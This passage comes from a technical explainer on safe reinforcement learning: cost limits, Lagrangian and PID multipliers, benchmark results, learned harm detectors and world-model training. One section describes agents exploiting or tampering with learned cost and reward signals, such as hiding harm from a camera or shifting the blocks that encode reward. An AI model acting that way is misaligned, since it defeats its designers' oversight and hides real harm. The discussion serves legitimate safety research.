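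Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. If the average over the worst 5% must stay below 0.01, the robot can take the short route only one time in 100, and it hurts a child in 1 of 2,000 episodes overall. This limit protects better against rare disasters, but the robot has fewer relevant episodes to learn from.

### Steadying the multiplier

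Stooke and colleagues traced the swings in cost to the plain multiplier update, which adds up past violations. When cost first exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ may still be too small to affect the agent's behaviour. By the time cost is back within budget, $\lambda$ has grown too large, and the agent is overcautious until $\lambda$ shrinks. Engineers know this behaviour from integral control, which responds only to accumulated error.

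Their remedy is PID control (proportional, integral and derivative), the standard method for thermostats and motors. With $\Delta = \hat J_C - d$, the new rule is

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\Delta + K_I I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where $I$ is the running total of $\Delta$, never allowed below zero, and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each response. Suppose the budget is 50 and cost jumps from 40 to 60. The proportional term responds at once to the excess of 10 and disappears as soon as cost returns to 50. The derivative term responds to the rise of 20. It can also act early: if cost climbs from 20 to 40, it pushes $\lambda$ up before the agent has broken the limit.

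Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that detected nearby hazards with a coarse distance sensor, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The proportional term damped most of the swings and gave higher returns for the same amount of violation. Speeding up the plain update also removed the swings, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less.

Delay in the multiplier is still a research problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a temporary extra weight whenever the policy is over budget. This weight is smaller when cost is more sensitive to slight changes in the network. On navigation and locomotion tasks, this brought policies back within budget faster.

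### A penalty that starts at the budget

Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O), from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, does without a learned multiplier. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The penalty is zero within the budget and grows in proportion to any excess. The P3O paper proves that the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

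With $\kappa = 5$ in the two-route example, the short route carries no penalty up to one trip in five, so the robot uses it. Beyond that, each extra injury adds a penalty of 5, more than the break-even 2.9, so the robot takes the short route on exactly one trip in five. An ordinary penalty of 5 would rule out the short route altogether. But the designer doesn't know the best multiplier in advance, and a very large $\kappa$ magnifies errors in estimating cost from a limited sample of episodes.

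### Results in Doom

Tomilin and colleagues compared these methods on HASARD's six Doom tasks. The table gives reward and cost on level 2, averaged over the end of training and five random seeds. The fixed penalty subtracts 1 from the reward for each unit of cost.

| Task | Budget | No limit | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | PID | Sauté | P3O |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 4.24 / 99.59 | 7.59 / 6.20 | 4.50 / 53.50 | 5.50 / 50.30 | 1.55 / 30.47 | 5.33 / 39.82 |
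| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 38.31 / 186.44 | 21.10 / 3.93 | 26.11 / 53.10 | 33.52 / 50.38 | 23.68 / 75.39 | 32.38 / 45.89 |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 61.94 / 62.22 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 28.75 / 5.72 | 32.92 / 5.15 | 3.72 / 4.80 | 31.91 / 4.85 |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 53.58 / 61.13 | 21.86 / 8.19 | 18.87 / 5.61 | 27.23 / 5.12 | 6.37 / 3.21 | 27.41 / 5.12 |
| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 324.69 / 608.07 | 162.01 / 61.19 | 105.01 / 52.39 | 162.16 / 50.77 | 119.42 / 159.30 | 247.05 / 178.56 |
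| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 40.09 / 19.63 | 40.37 / 15.56 | 19.57 / 5.34 | 20.84 / 4.92 | 20.79 / 9.97 | 25.48 / 6.97 |

The fixed penalty gave very uneven results. In Remedy Rush, the agent did almost nothing, earning a reward of 0.01 and incurring a cost of 0.03. In Detonator's Dilemma, the same penalty weight left cost at three times the budget. In Armament Burden, it gave the highest reward of any method and kept cost very low, perhaps because an overloaded agent moves slowly and loses reward anyway.

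Lagrangian PPO ended 5% to 14% over budget in all six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to the constant adjustment of the multiplier, which makes cost fluctuate around the limit. Across all three levels, PID control earned more reward than plain Lagrangian PPO in all 18 comparisons and had a lower cost in 16. Its average cost was never more than 5% over budget.

Tomilin and colleagues call PID "arguably the most effective method", but that judgement depends on accepting small overshoots. P3O stayed strictly within budget in 10 of the 18 comparisons and PID in 9. However, P3O's failures were much worse, and its cost in Precipice Plunge was between 3.5 and 8.6 times the budget. Sauté also failed there, with a level 1 cost of 424.35, close to the 475.62 of an agent with no limit.

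A budget of zero is harder still. No policy can keep its cost strictly below zero, so the condition that makes the Lagrangian method reliable does not hold, and $\lambda$ can never decrease because cost is never under budget. In HASARD's version with severe consequences for any violation, Lagrangian PPO earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, Precipice Plunge, it learned to climb down and earned 194.4, while the agent with a fixed penalty jumped and earned 37.00.

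### SafeVLA's limit for household robots

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang and colleagues applied a cost limit to a vision-language-action model. They defined unsafe behaviour, provoked it, trained the model under the limit and tested the result.

They define unsafe behaviour with *safety predicates*, logical tests that return 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Some tests, such as the one for getting stuck in corners, apply to a single step. Others, such as the one for blind-spot collisions, apply to a sequence of steps, because the violation depends on what the robot observed earlier.

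To provoke violations, the researchers used 150,000 simulated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects, and ensured that the scenes included the five hazards in Safety-CHORES. They started from SPOC-DINOv2 and trained the robot with Lagrangian PPO for 15 million steps on the two shorter tasks and 25 million on fetching. For finding objects, they set the limit at about 2.3 violations per episode, 20% of the level that FLaRe, the version trained only for task success, had reached in training. They then tested the robot in unfamiliar houses, with changed colours, lighting and materials, and on impossible tasks.

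The table compares success and cost with those of FLaRe and of a version of FLaRe that subtracts cost from reward:

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Find an object | 0.822 / 12.356 | 0.750 / 4.755 | 0.865 / 1.854 |
| Pick up an object | 0.912 / 7.076 | 0.918 / 7.496 | 0.928 / 0.372 |
| Find and pick up (fetch) | 0.605 / 43.364 | 0.450 / 18.190 | 0.637 / 8.084 |

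Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA has 83.58% lower cost than FLaRe and 3.85% higher success, a gain of about three percentage points. The paper gives two values for SafeVLA's fetch cost, 8.084 in the main comparison and 8.984 in the tests with changed scenes. The 83.58% is the reduction in cost summed over the three tasks, calculated with the first value. With the second, the reduction would be about 82%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion.

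The worst episodes also improved, although the limit applied only to the average cost. The highest cost in the tests was 1/35 of FLaRe's. The correlation between cost and task success also weakened, from −0.39 to −0.18. But a robot that commits eight violations per fetch is still far from safe, and the limit was based on FLaRe's behaviour rather than on a judgement about how much damage a household would accept.

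When the researchers trained the robot in simplified one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost on the object-finding task rose from 1.854 to 5.01, slightly higher than with the fixed penalty, and its success fell from 0.865 to 0.645. The comparison removed the extra rooms and the hazards together, so it can't separate their effects. But a robot trained under a limit can learn to avoid only the violations that occur in training, and the multiplier stops rising once training cost is within budget, however dangerous the robot would be elsewhere.

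A limit met in training may not hold when conditions change. Changing the colours in the scene raised the fetch cost from 8.984 to 15.337. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective, with no mechanism to enforce the limit while the robot operates. *ShieldVLA* similarly argues that limits on average cost often leave some violations or make robots too cautious. Its method, which learns to estimate where the robot can still stay safe, had 57% lower cost than SafeVLA on average and a success rate 0.13 higher.

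### Limits without a critic

Many newer models train with GRPO, which has no critic. The obvious way to add a limit is to subtract weighted cost from reward and then standardise the result within the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this distorts the multipliers. If $\sigma_C$ is the spread of costs in the group and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the combined score, the actual weight on standardised cost is

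$$\tilde\lambda_C = \lambda_C\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}$$

The rarer a harm is, the less effect its multiplier has. Suppose a robot tries to pick up a mug eight times, succeeds four times and knocks over a lamp once, and that reward and cost have equal multipliers. The standard deviation is 0.5 for reward and about 0.33 for cost, so cost gets only two thirds as much weight as reward. If the robot made 100 attempts with the same success rate and knocked over one lamp, cost would get a fifth as much weight as reward.

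Constrained GRPO standardises reward and cost separately before combining them:

$$\hat A_i = \lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda_C\,\frac{C_i-\bar C}{\sigma_C}$$

Here $\bar R$ and $\bar C$ are the group averages, and the multipliers, including the one on reward, always add up to 1. Each cost is 1 if an attempt broke the rule and 0 if it didn't, so a budget of 0.01 means at most 1% of attempts may break it. A rare accident now has a strong effect on the update, but a group with no accidents still provides no information about them.

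Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. Standardising removes the scale of the costs, so two attempts with costs of 1 and 2 would get the same advantages as two with costs of 100 and 200. This doesn't matter when every cost is 0 or 1, but it would if a designer wanted serious injuries to count for more.

They first tried both versions in a small grid world with lava and a battery that runs down, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Training was steadier with separate standardisation, and violations rose towards the limit. Combining before standardising kept violations near zero, even with small multipliers. They see this as a drawback because the multipliers no longer control behaviour, although someone who cares mainly about safety might prefer it.

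The driving experiments are a harder test. Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to plan short drives, with a 1% limit on violations of each of three rules: avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and driving in the right direction. In ordinary test scenes, the starting model stayed on the drivable area 78.9% of the time. Constrained GRPO raised this to 92.8%, compared with 88.7% for a version that combined reward and cost first and 89.1% for Lagrangian PPO.

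Even with separate standardisation, constrained GRPO caused collisions in 4.3% of ordinary scenes, more than four times the limit, while Lagrangian PPO caused them in 1.4%. In a harder set of artificial scenes, the rates were 14.7% for constrained GRPO and 10.5% for Lagrangian PPO. Separate standardisation improves GRPO, but these results don't show that constrained GRPO is safer than a method with critics, such as Lagrangian PPO. *SafeDojo* also uses a constrained form of GRPO, inside a learned simulator.

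### Is a limit only a penalty with a tuned weight?

This objection has some mathematical support. When the Lagrangian method works as intended, the best policy within the budget also maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost for the final value of $\lambda$. A designer who knew that value in advance could use it as a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty sometimes performs better, as it did in Armament Burden.

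But even the right penalty weight may not be enough to determine the policy. In the two-route example, with a fixed penalty of 2.9, a policy that never harms anyone scores the same as one that causes harm in 5% of episodes. The budget is needed to select the one-in-five mix of routes.

The right weight also depends on details unrelated to safety. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required weight 10 times as large. In the two-route example, raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the required weight from 2.9 to 0.88. A fixed weight of 1 would stop the robot from taking the short route when $\gamma$ is 0.999 but not when it is 0.99, whereas a 1% budget allows the short route on one trip in five at either value.

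Experiments mostly favour the adjustable weight. Zhang and colleagues compared SafeVLA with several fixed penalties, and none that met the cost limit succeeded as often. In the driving experiments, a model trained with fixed weights chosen to address its initial weaknesses stayed on the drivable area in only 76.5% of ordinary scenes, a lower share than before training. Designers could search for better weights, but each attempt requires another training run, and in HASARD the results were very sensitive to the choice. In a separate set of runs on level 1 of Remedy Rush, a weight of 1 gave a reward of 18.30 with cost still over budget at 6.03, and a weight of 2 reduced the reward to zero.

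Even with a limit on harm, the designer must still judge how serious different harms are. SafeVLA adds all its hazards into one cost with one multiplier, so touching a lit stove counts the same as bumping into a wall in a tight corner. If the robot can avoid many bumps by occasionally brushing against the stove, doing so lowers its total cost. Separate limits would prevent that trade, but the designer would then have to choose one for each hazard and find a policy that meets them all.

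## Teaching an agent to recognise harm from images

SafeVLA could train under a cost limit because its simulator tracked every object, which let hand-written safety predicates count each violation. In a real kitchen, a robot needs a way to compute this cost from camera images before a designer can set a limit on it.

One approach is to ask people which behaviour is harmful and train a network on their answers. Another is to take an existing vision-language model and compare each image with written descriptions of danger. A network can also learn to predict contact, as in *SafeDojo*. The methods that rely on people's answers or captions differ in what they need and how they fail:

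| Method | Input | Training labels | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on imagined clips | Video from a learned simulator | "Good", "unsafe" or "neutral", or a hand-drawn curve | Poor simulation, harm with no visible warning |
| Comparisons with reasons | Pairs of clips from a learned simulator | Which clips are safe, and which is better | Wrong safety answers, reliance on colour |
| Image-text similarity | A camera image and a set of captions | None, but someone writes the captions | Responding to the scene instead of the hazard |

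### Labelling accidents that never happened

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST that moves the accidents of trial-and-error learning into a learned simulator. The system first trains a network on recordings of earlier behaviour to predict what the agent would observe after each action. It then uses this simulator to generate short clips for a person to label. Most randomly chosen clips would teach it little, so it searches for four kinds:

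- clips on which several versions of the reward model disagree
- clips with the highest predicted reward, which may expose bad behaviour that the model scores highly
- clips with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger
- clips unlike any that the person has already labelled

For each kind, a function $J(\tau)$ measures how well a clip $\tau$ fits the description, and the system looks for the clip that maximises

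$$J(\tau) + w\log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the clip's probability under the learned simulator. The weight $w$ keeps the clips realistic. If it is too low, the search can produce images that nobody could interpret.

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several networks learn to predict these labels, and each label $k$ has a fixed reward $R_k$, so the predicted reward for a step is

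$$\hat R = \sum_k p(k)\,R_k.$$

The system generates new clips with the updated model and repeats the process until the person is satisfied. To act, the agent simulates many action sequences, scores them with the reward model and carries out the best one.

Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. A reward model that learned from imagined examples recognised every unsafe state, and the agent using it never entered the trap. Agents whose reward models had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time.

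### Apples on a platform without walls

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people and a 3D world in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent received images of 96 by 72 pixels and had up to 900 steps to eat three apples on a platform it could fall off. To build the simulator, 20 contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world while trying to stay on the platform. Labelling took another ten hours. Contractors drew a curve for each imagined clip instead of choosing labels. The curve was high when the agent was near an apple and negative when it was near the edge. When acting, the agent imagined 128 sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one and then planned again.

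ReQueST caused between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, which the researchers summarise as an order of magnitude. Even in the best case, the standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. All the falls during ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings of those mistakes and repeated the whole process, the finished agent was about as safe as before. But it ate only two of the three apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

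Learned simulators have improved a great deal since 2022, but better images would do little to remove some of the method's limits. People must be able to explore the environment safely, which is harder with a helicopter than on a platform. The method also works best when danger is visible in advance. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where almost nothing comes between a safe state and a broken cup.

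### Asking why one clip is better

Searching for informative clips is slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (July 2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues ran ReQueST on a car-racing game. Each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to compute, and one of the best resulting models required about four hours of waiting. In their own method, DROPJ, a person plays the game inside the learned simulator and sometimes drives onto the grass on purpose. Five minutes of play produced more varied clips than the search did.

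The system then shows the person pairs of 20-step clips and asks whether each one is safe. Only if both are safe does it ask which is better. The answers determine a label $\mu$:

- 1 if only the first clip is safe, and 0 if only the second is
- 0.75 if both are safe and the first is better, and 0.25 if the second is
- 0.5 if both are unsafe, or if both are safe and equally good

The reward model learns to match $\mu$ with its predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip,

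$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' total predicted rewards. An exact match requires

$$R_1 - R_2 = \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

For $\mu = 0.75$, the difference is about 1.1. For $\mu = 1$, no finite difference is large enough, so training keeps increasing the difference between the safe and unsafe clips. Ordinary preference learning uses a label of 1 in both cases, so it can't distinguish a preference for a car that stayed off the grass from a preference for one that went a little further.

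Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that these labels make the reward model prioritise safety. The proof shows that safety answers have a stronger effect on training when the model is uncertain, but it does not guarantee how the car will drive.

The experiments support the idea. After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes to answer, the car drove on the grass significantly less than cars trained on preferences without reasons. It slowed down for bends and earned a lower return than the best of those cars. A car trained on another person's answers stayed entirely off the grass in ten test episodes, with an average return of 2,086. An agent trained directly on the game's reward earned about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on grass while learning. DROPJ's agent spent none, although the 600 human-driven episodes used to build the simulator included some deliberately unsafe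 driving.

The method still worked when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, but failed once more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip were wrong. When both people answered, they disagreed on only about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip. However, they both skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because of glitches in the simulation and partly because the clips were ambiguous, and ambiguous cases may be where a robot in a home most needs guidance.

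The reward model also seems to have learned a shortcut based on colour. The car still drove well when either the road or the grass was a different colour, but much worse when both were. Two unsafe clips also count as equally bad, so the model can't learn from such a pair whether brushing the verge is better than driving into the woods.

In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the designer gives each hazard its own weight. When collisions with other cars had less weight, the agent also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed its car into them.

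Each method learns a single reward covering both the task and safety, so neither directly provides a separate cost with a budget. In ReQueST, the predicted probability of "unsafe" could serve as that cost.

### Comparing images with descriptions of danger

Collecting answers for every new environment takes time, and an existing vision-language model may already recognise danger. CLIP, a 2021 model, measures how well an image matches a sentence, much as MineCLIP does for video. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP, with its weights fixed, to train simulated cars. The simulators recorded a cost only when a collision began, and the researchers hoped CLIP's scores would rise earlier, as a barrier came into view.

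In the racing task, they wrote four captions about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The danger score of an image $o$ is its average similarity to the danger captions $g_1,\dots,g_4$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$c_{\text{img}}(o) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\mathrm{sim}(o,g_n)+1}{2}$$

The average danger score over a round of training, $\bar c_{\text{img}}$, then enters the multiplier update:

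$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_C - d) + \eta(\bar c_{\text{img}} - \tau_0)\big)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau_0 = 0.5$, a high danger score should raise $\lambda$ before many collisions happen. The safe captions provide a small reward bonus at every step. A confidence weight $\kappa$ shrinks this bonus when an image matches both groups of captions about equally well. The policy's inputs are speeds, positions and distance readings, so CLIP affects only its training.

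The June 2026 paper reports that, on a racetrack with barriers, its method kept average cost at 22.5, within a budget of 25, and achieved a return of 31.8. Constrained methods without CLIP achieved almost no return. In medium traffic in the MetaDrive driving simulator, the share of catastrophic episodes, those with more than four times the budgeted cost, fell from 41% to 26%. In one plotted race, the danger score rose several steps before a collision.

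### The same researchers test the warning

In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) re-evaluated the method and found no evidence of early warning. The danger score averaged 0.624 on the racetrack, so it contributed $0.01 \times 0.124$, or about 0.001, to the update. The code added this to the gap between cost and budget, which was typically about 15. Removing the CLIP term from the recorded updates changed $\lambda$ by less than 0.0004 in every run. Averaging over a whole round also discards the order of events, so even a perfect warning signal would lose its timing.

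The racing results were also misleading. The return of 31.8 included CLIP's bonus, and without it the cars earned 0.06. None of the tested policies completed any of the track's seven stages. Cost mostly reflected how far each car moved.

In traffic, the improvement appeared in a different setting from before:

| Catastrophic episodes, without → with CLIP | June | September |
|---|---:|---:|
| MetaDrive, easy | 30% → 35% | 14.0% → 32.7% |
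| MetaDrive, medium | 41% → 26% | 26.0% → 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 33% → 31% | 31.6% → 19.4% |
| Car among obstacles (Bullet) | 7.5% → 5.0% | 13.2% → 12.7% |

The September evaluation used more episodes and kept the traffic fixed, whereas it had previously changed at every reset. Even so, two sets of policies trained with the same settings differed by about 7 to 8 percentage points, so the 12-point gain on the hard setting is imprecise. Some of the gain may also come from inactivity, since 28.6% of the hard episodes with CLIP had no cost and little or no return, compared with 5.2% without CLIP.

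A third paper, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026), examines what the scores measure. Tetteh and Fleming recorded racing cars that had never trained with CLIP and scored the images afterwards, so the scores could not have influenced the driving. Across 130 collisions, the confidence weight $\kappa$ fell for about 20 steps before impact, so the images contained some advance information, but the danger score did not rise.

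Their explanation is that a car about to crash is often already pointing away from the track. All the captions describe a car being driven, mostly on a racetrack, so the image matches them less well even if no barrier is in view. Several tests support this:

- **Distance to the hazard.** The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away. When it was near, the fall was 0.34, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.
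- **Meaning of the captions.** Similarity to the safe captions fell by 0.53 standard deviations before a collision. Similarity to negated versions, such as "the racecar is not centered on the track", fell by 0.51. Captions about fruit and violinists reversed the effect.
- **Safe and danger groups.** A score based on what all eight captions had in common, with no distinction between safe and dangerous, kept 73% of the effect.
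- **Camera position.** On the racetrack, only the driver's view gave a clear signal. In another task, only the overhead views did, and in MetaDrive there was no clear signal before any of 416 collisions.

The researchers also replaced $\kappa$ with a constant during training on hard traffic. The catastrophe rate was 17.6%, compared with 19.2% with the real weight and 28.1% without CLIP, so the safety gain didn't require the confidence weight to track the current image. However, the bonus as a whole may still have depended on the image. If it had the same form as in September, it still included the image's similarity to the safe captions.

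The later papers undermine most of the June claim about early warning. The drop in catastrophes on hard traffic may be real, but it isn't evidence that CLIP recognised approaching collisions. The criticism applies to one small version of CLIP and one set of captions. A larger version's danger score rose before collisions, and so did the small version's when it used two more distinct captions. Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether approaching hazards caused those rises. Newer vision-language models may well do better, but a designer should run the same checks on them before relying on their scores.

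### How small errors use up a safety budget

A detector that checks every step of a 1,000-step episode with a 1% false-alarm rate will record about 10 harms that did not happen. If the limit is 5 recorded harms per episode, an agent that does no harm will still reach twice its limit.

More generally, let $C$ be the true average cost, $T$ the number of steps, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $m$ the share of real violations that the detector misses. If violations are rare, the recorded cost is about $(1-m)C + fT$. Keeping it within the budget $d$ requires

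$$C \le \frac{d - fT}{1-m}.$$

This follows the same logic as the October paper's result that a signal whose average is a linear function of true cost changes only the effective budget. In the example, that budget is negative, so no policy can meet it.

The multiplier then keeps rising. With a step size of 0.01 and a constant excess of 5, $\lambda$ grows by 0.05 per update and reaches 50 after 1,000 updates. Suppose picking up the mug earns 1 point and carries a 3% chance of knocking over a glass. The expected penalty is $0.03 \times 50 = 1.5$, so the robot does better by leaving the mug alone. Standing still doesn't stop the false alarms, but it avoids real harm, which $\lambda$ now penalises heavily. If the robot can end the episode by signalling that it has finished, it can also avoid most of the false alarms. Something similar happened in HASARD with a budget of zero.

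Missed hazards have the opposite effect. If the detector raises no false alarms but misses half of all violations, a robot that appears to meet a budget of 5 actually causes 10. The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3% and 60% of violations missed, the effective budget is $(5-3)/0.4 = 5$, which matches the intended budget even though the detector misses most violations.

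The formula assumes that the detector misses every kind of harm equally often. If it recognises broken glass but never recognises a burn, the limit gives no protection against burns.

Raising the budget to 15 would correct for 10 false alarms, but only while the false-alarm rate stays the same. If the rate dropped to 0.5% in another house, the robot could cause 10 real violations per episode, and if it rose to 2%, even a harmless robot would exceed the budget again. To keep false alarms to a tenth of the original budget or less, the detector could make at most one per 2,000 steps.

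### Can an agent exploit a learned cost?

In principle, an agent could exploit a model that recognises harm from images by finding harmful actions that the model scores as safe. For example, a robot could turn its camera away before reversing into a table. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ increases the benefit of such tricks as well as that of being careful. The tricks would also be hard to notice, because the task gets done and the recorded cost falls.

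A direct test would train a policy against a learned cost and compare the recorded cost with the actual harm. ReQueST provides related evidence, since Reddy and colleagues measured how often the reward model classified neutral or unsafe states as good. Models trained only on behaviour from the training environment wrongly predicted that moving past the goal was good. ReQueST's search for clips with high predicted reward exposed such errors, and its models rarely made them after training. A designer could test a separate cost model in the same way, by searching for clips with high reward and low predicted cost and asking people whether the clips are safe.

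Agents can also interfere with the signal. In a second 3D task, Rahtz and colleagues encoded the reward in the distance between two blocks that the agent could touch. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value until the end of the episode, and it hardly learned to collect apples. ReQueST's agent learned the task, though it still sometimes touched the blocks. A robot that can move or cover a camera could tamper with a learned cost in a similar way. Human feedback helps only if people can recognise the tampering, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable systems.

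## Learning from imagined accidents in a world model

A policy that learns by trial and error needs accidents to learn from. PPO, for example, makes an unsafe action less likely only after it has led to a collision. *SafeDojo* reports that one SafeVLA model went through 4,282 unsafe episodes while training on a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

The methods below train or steer the policy with a *world model*, a learned simulator like the one ReQueST used to produce clips for people to label. The agent can then make many of its mistakes inside the model's predictions. Training still needs some recorded accidents, because a model trained without examples of a falling glass is unlikely to predict one well, but it can reuse each recording many times.

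### The parts of a world model

Suppose the robot sees a mug beside a glass. An *image encoder* compresses the camera image $o_t$ into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A memory $h_t$ carries information from earlier images, such as the position of a glass that is now behind the robot's arm. The *latent dynamics* update this memory after each action and predict the next list of numbers before the next image arrives:

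$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Training brings the prediction $\hat z_t$ closer to the $z_t$ that the encoder computes from the real image. Two smaller networks, the *reward head* and the *cost head*, learn to predict the recorded reward and cost from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

An *imagined rollout* starts from a recorded moment. The policy chooses an action, the dynamics model predicts the next state, and the two heads predict that state's reward and cost. This repeats for a fixed number of steps without moving the robot. If the robot's elbow would hit the glass at step 9, the cost head should predict a high cost at that step, and training can make the actions that led to the collision less likely.

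However, the compressed state may leave out the glass. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that two histories can lead to the same reward predictions but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. Many world models therefore include a decoder that reconstructs the whole image, which encourages the state to retain objects that don't affect the reward.

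### SafeDreamer's planning under a cost limit

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a cost head and a cost limit to DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model agent. One version plans at every step. It samples many short action sequences, some at random and some from a policy trained only for reward, and simulates each one. To compare a sequence with the budget for a whole episode, it scales up the predicted cost:

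$$\text{estimated episode cost} = \frac{\text{predicted cost over } H \text{ steps}}{H}\times L$$

Here $H$ is the plan length and $L$ is the episode length. With a 15-step plan and a 1,000-step episode, one predicted collision counts as about 67, so the planner rejects the plan under any modest budget.

If enough sequences are within budget, the planner ranks those by predicted return. Otherwise, it ranks all of them by predicted harm, from least to most. It then samples new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats this process several times, and carries out only the first action of the resulting sequence before planning again.

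A short plan can't show harm that comes later, so SafeDreamer also trains two critics, one for future reward and one for future cost. In simplified form, the estimated cost from state $s_t$ is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k \hat c_{t+k} + \gamma^H V_C(s_{t+H})$$

where $V_C$ is the cost critic's estimate of everything after the plan ends. The critic matters even when the predictions are perfect. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the true simulator but had no cost critic, and it struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles.

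Planning at every step is slow, so another version of SafeDreamer trains a policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, with a multiplier on cost. On five navigation tasks learned from images, this version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, while its cost was 94.3% lower and close to zero. Its agents also reached their goals, which matters because an agent could achieve zero cost in these tasks by standing still, since it starts clear of obstacles.

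Neither version was better on every task. The planner earned more reward among moving obstacles, while the agent with the trained policy learned to push a box quickly by wedging its head into a gap. In further tests, the image reconstruction loss and the size of the compressed state both strongly affected how far cost fell, which supports the concern that the state may leave out hazards. The agents still acted in the environment for 2 million steps per task to gather experience, and the near-zero cost was measured at the end of training.

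*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to switch between a task policy, trained to maximise reward, and a safe policy, trained to minimise cost while imitating the task policy where it can. Before each action, the system simulates the task policy for several steps and adds up the predicted cost. If the total exceeds the budget, the safe policy chooses the action. The agents reached near-zero cost with a tenth of the interaction allowed to the comparison methods, none of which used a world model. The paper tests them only on tasks in which a simulated point or car moves in a circle without crossing a boundary. The system also simulates only a few steps ahead, so a faster robot might detect a collision too late for the safe policy to avoid it.

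### SafeDojo's training loop

SafeDojo, introduced in June 2026, applies the idea to vision-language-action models. Its world model is a 14-billion-parameter video generator that produces both camera frames and compressed states. For each suite of four tasks, the developers trained it on 1,500 simulated trajectories, half of them with collisions. These 750 unsafe trajectories are less than a fifth of the 4,282 that SafeVLA accumulated, and training the policy adds no further unsafe trajectories.

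The policy starts as a model trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations. *SafeDojo* then improves it as follows:

1. The policy receives an image and an instruction and proposes a chunk of eight actions. Each action moves and turns the robot's hand and sets its gripper.
2. A contact predictor takes the compressed current scene and the eight proposed actions, and estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.
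3. The world model generates the next eight frames, and the policy uses the result to propose another chunk. A rollout can last 240 steps, or 512 on long tasks.
4. A success classifier scores every generated frame. The average score is the rollout's reward, $r_i$.
5. The mean contact probability over the 16 riskiest steps is the rollout's cost, $c_i$.
6. After 16 rollouts from the same starting point, the algorithm compares them and updates the policy.

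As in constrained GRPO, the comparison standardises reward and cost separately before weighting cost by the multiplier $\lambda$. The update for $\lambda$ is the usual one, with a step size of 0.05 and a budget of 0.2 for the group's average cost.

SafeDojo's cost averages only the 16 riskiest steps, so a long episode doesn't dilute a short collision. If the contact probability is 0.9 for 16 steps and zero for the other 224, the average over the episode is only 0.06, but SafeDojo's cost is 0.9. However, the measure can understate both very short and very long contacts. If contact is certain for three steps and the probability is zero for the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is under the budget of 0.2. Pushing against an obstacle for 200 steps has the same cost as pushing for 16.

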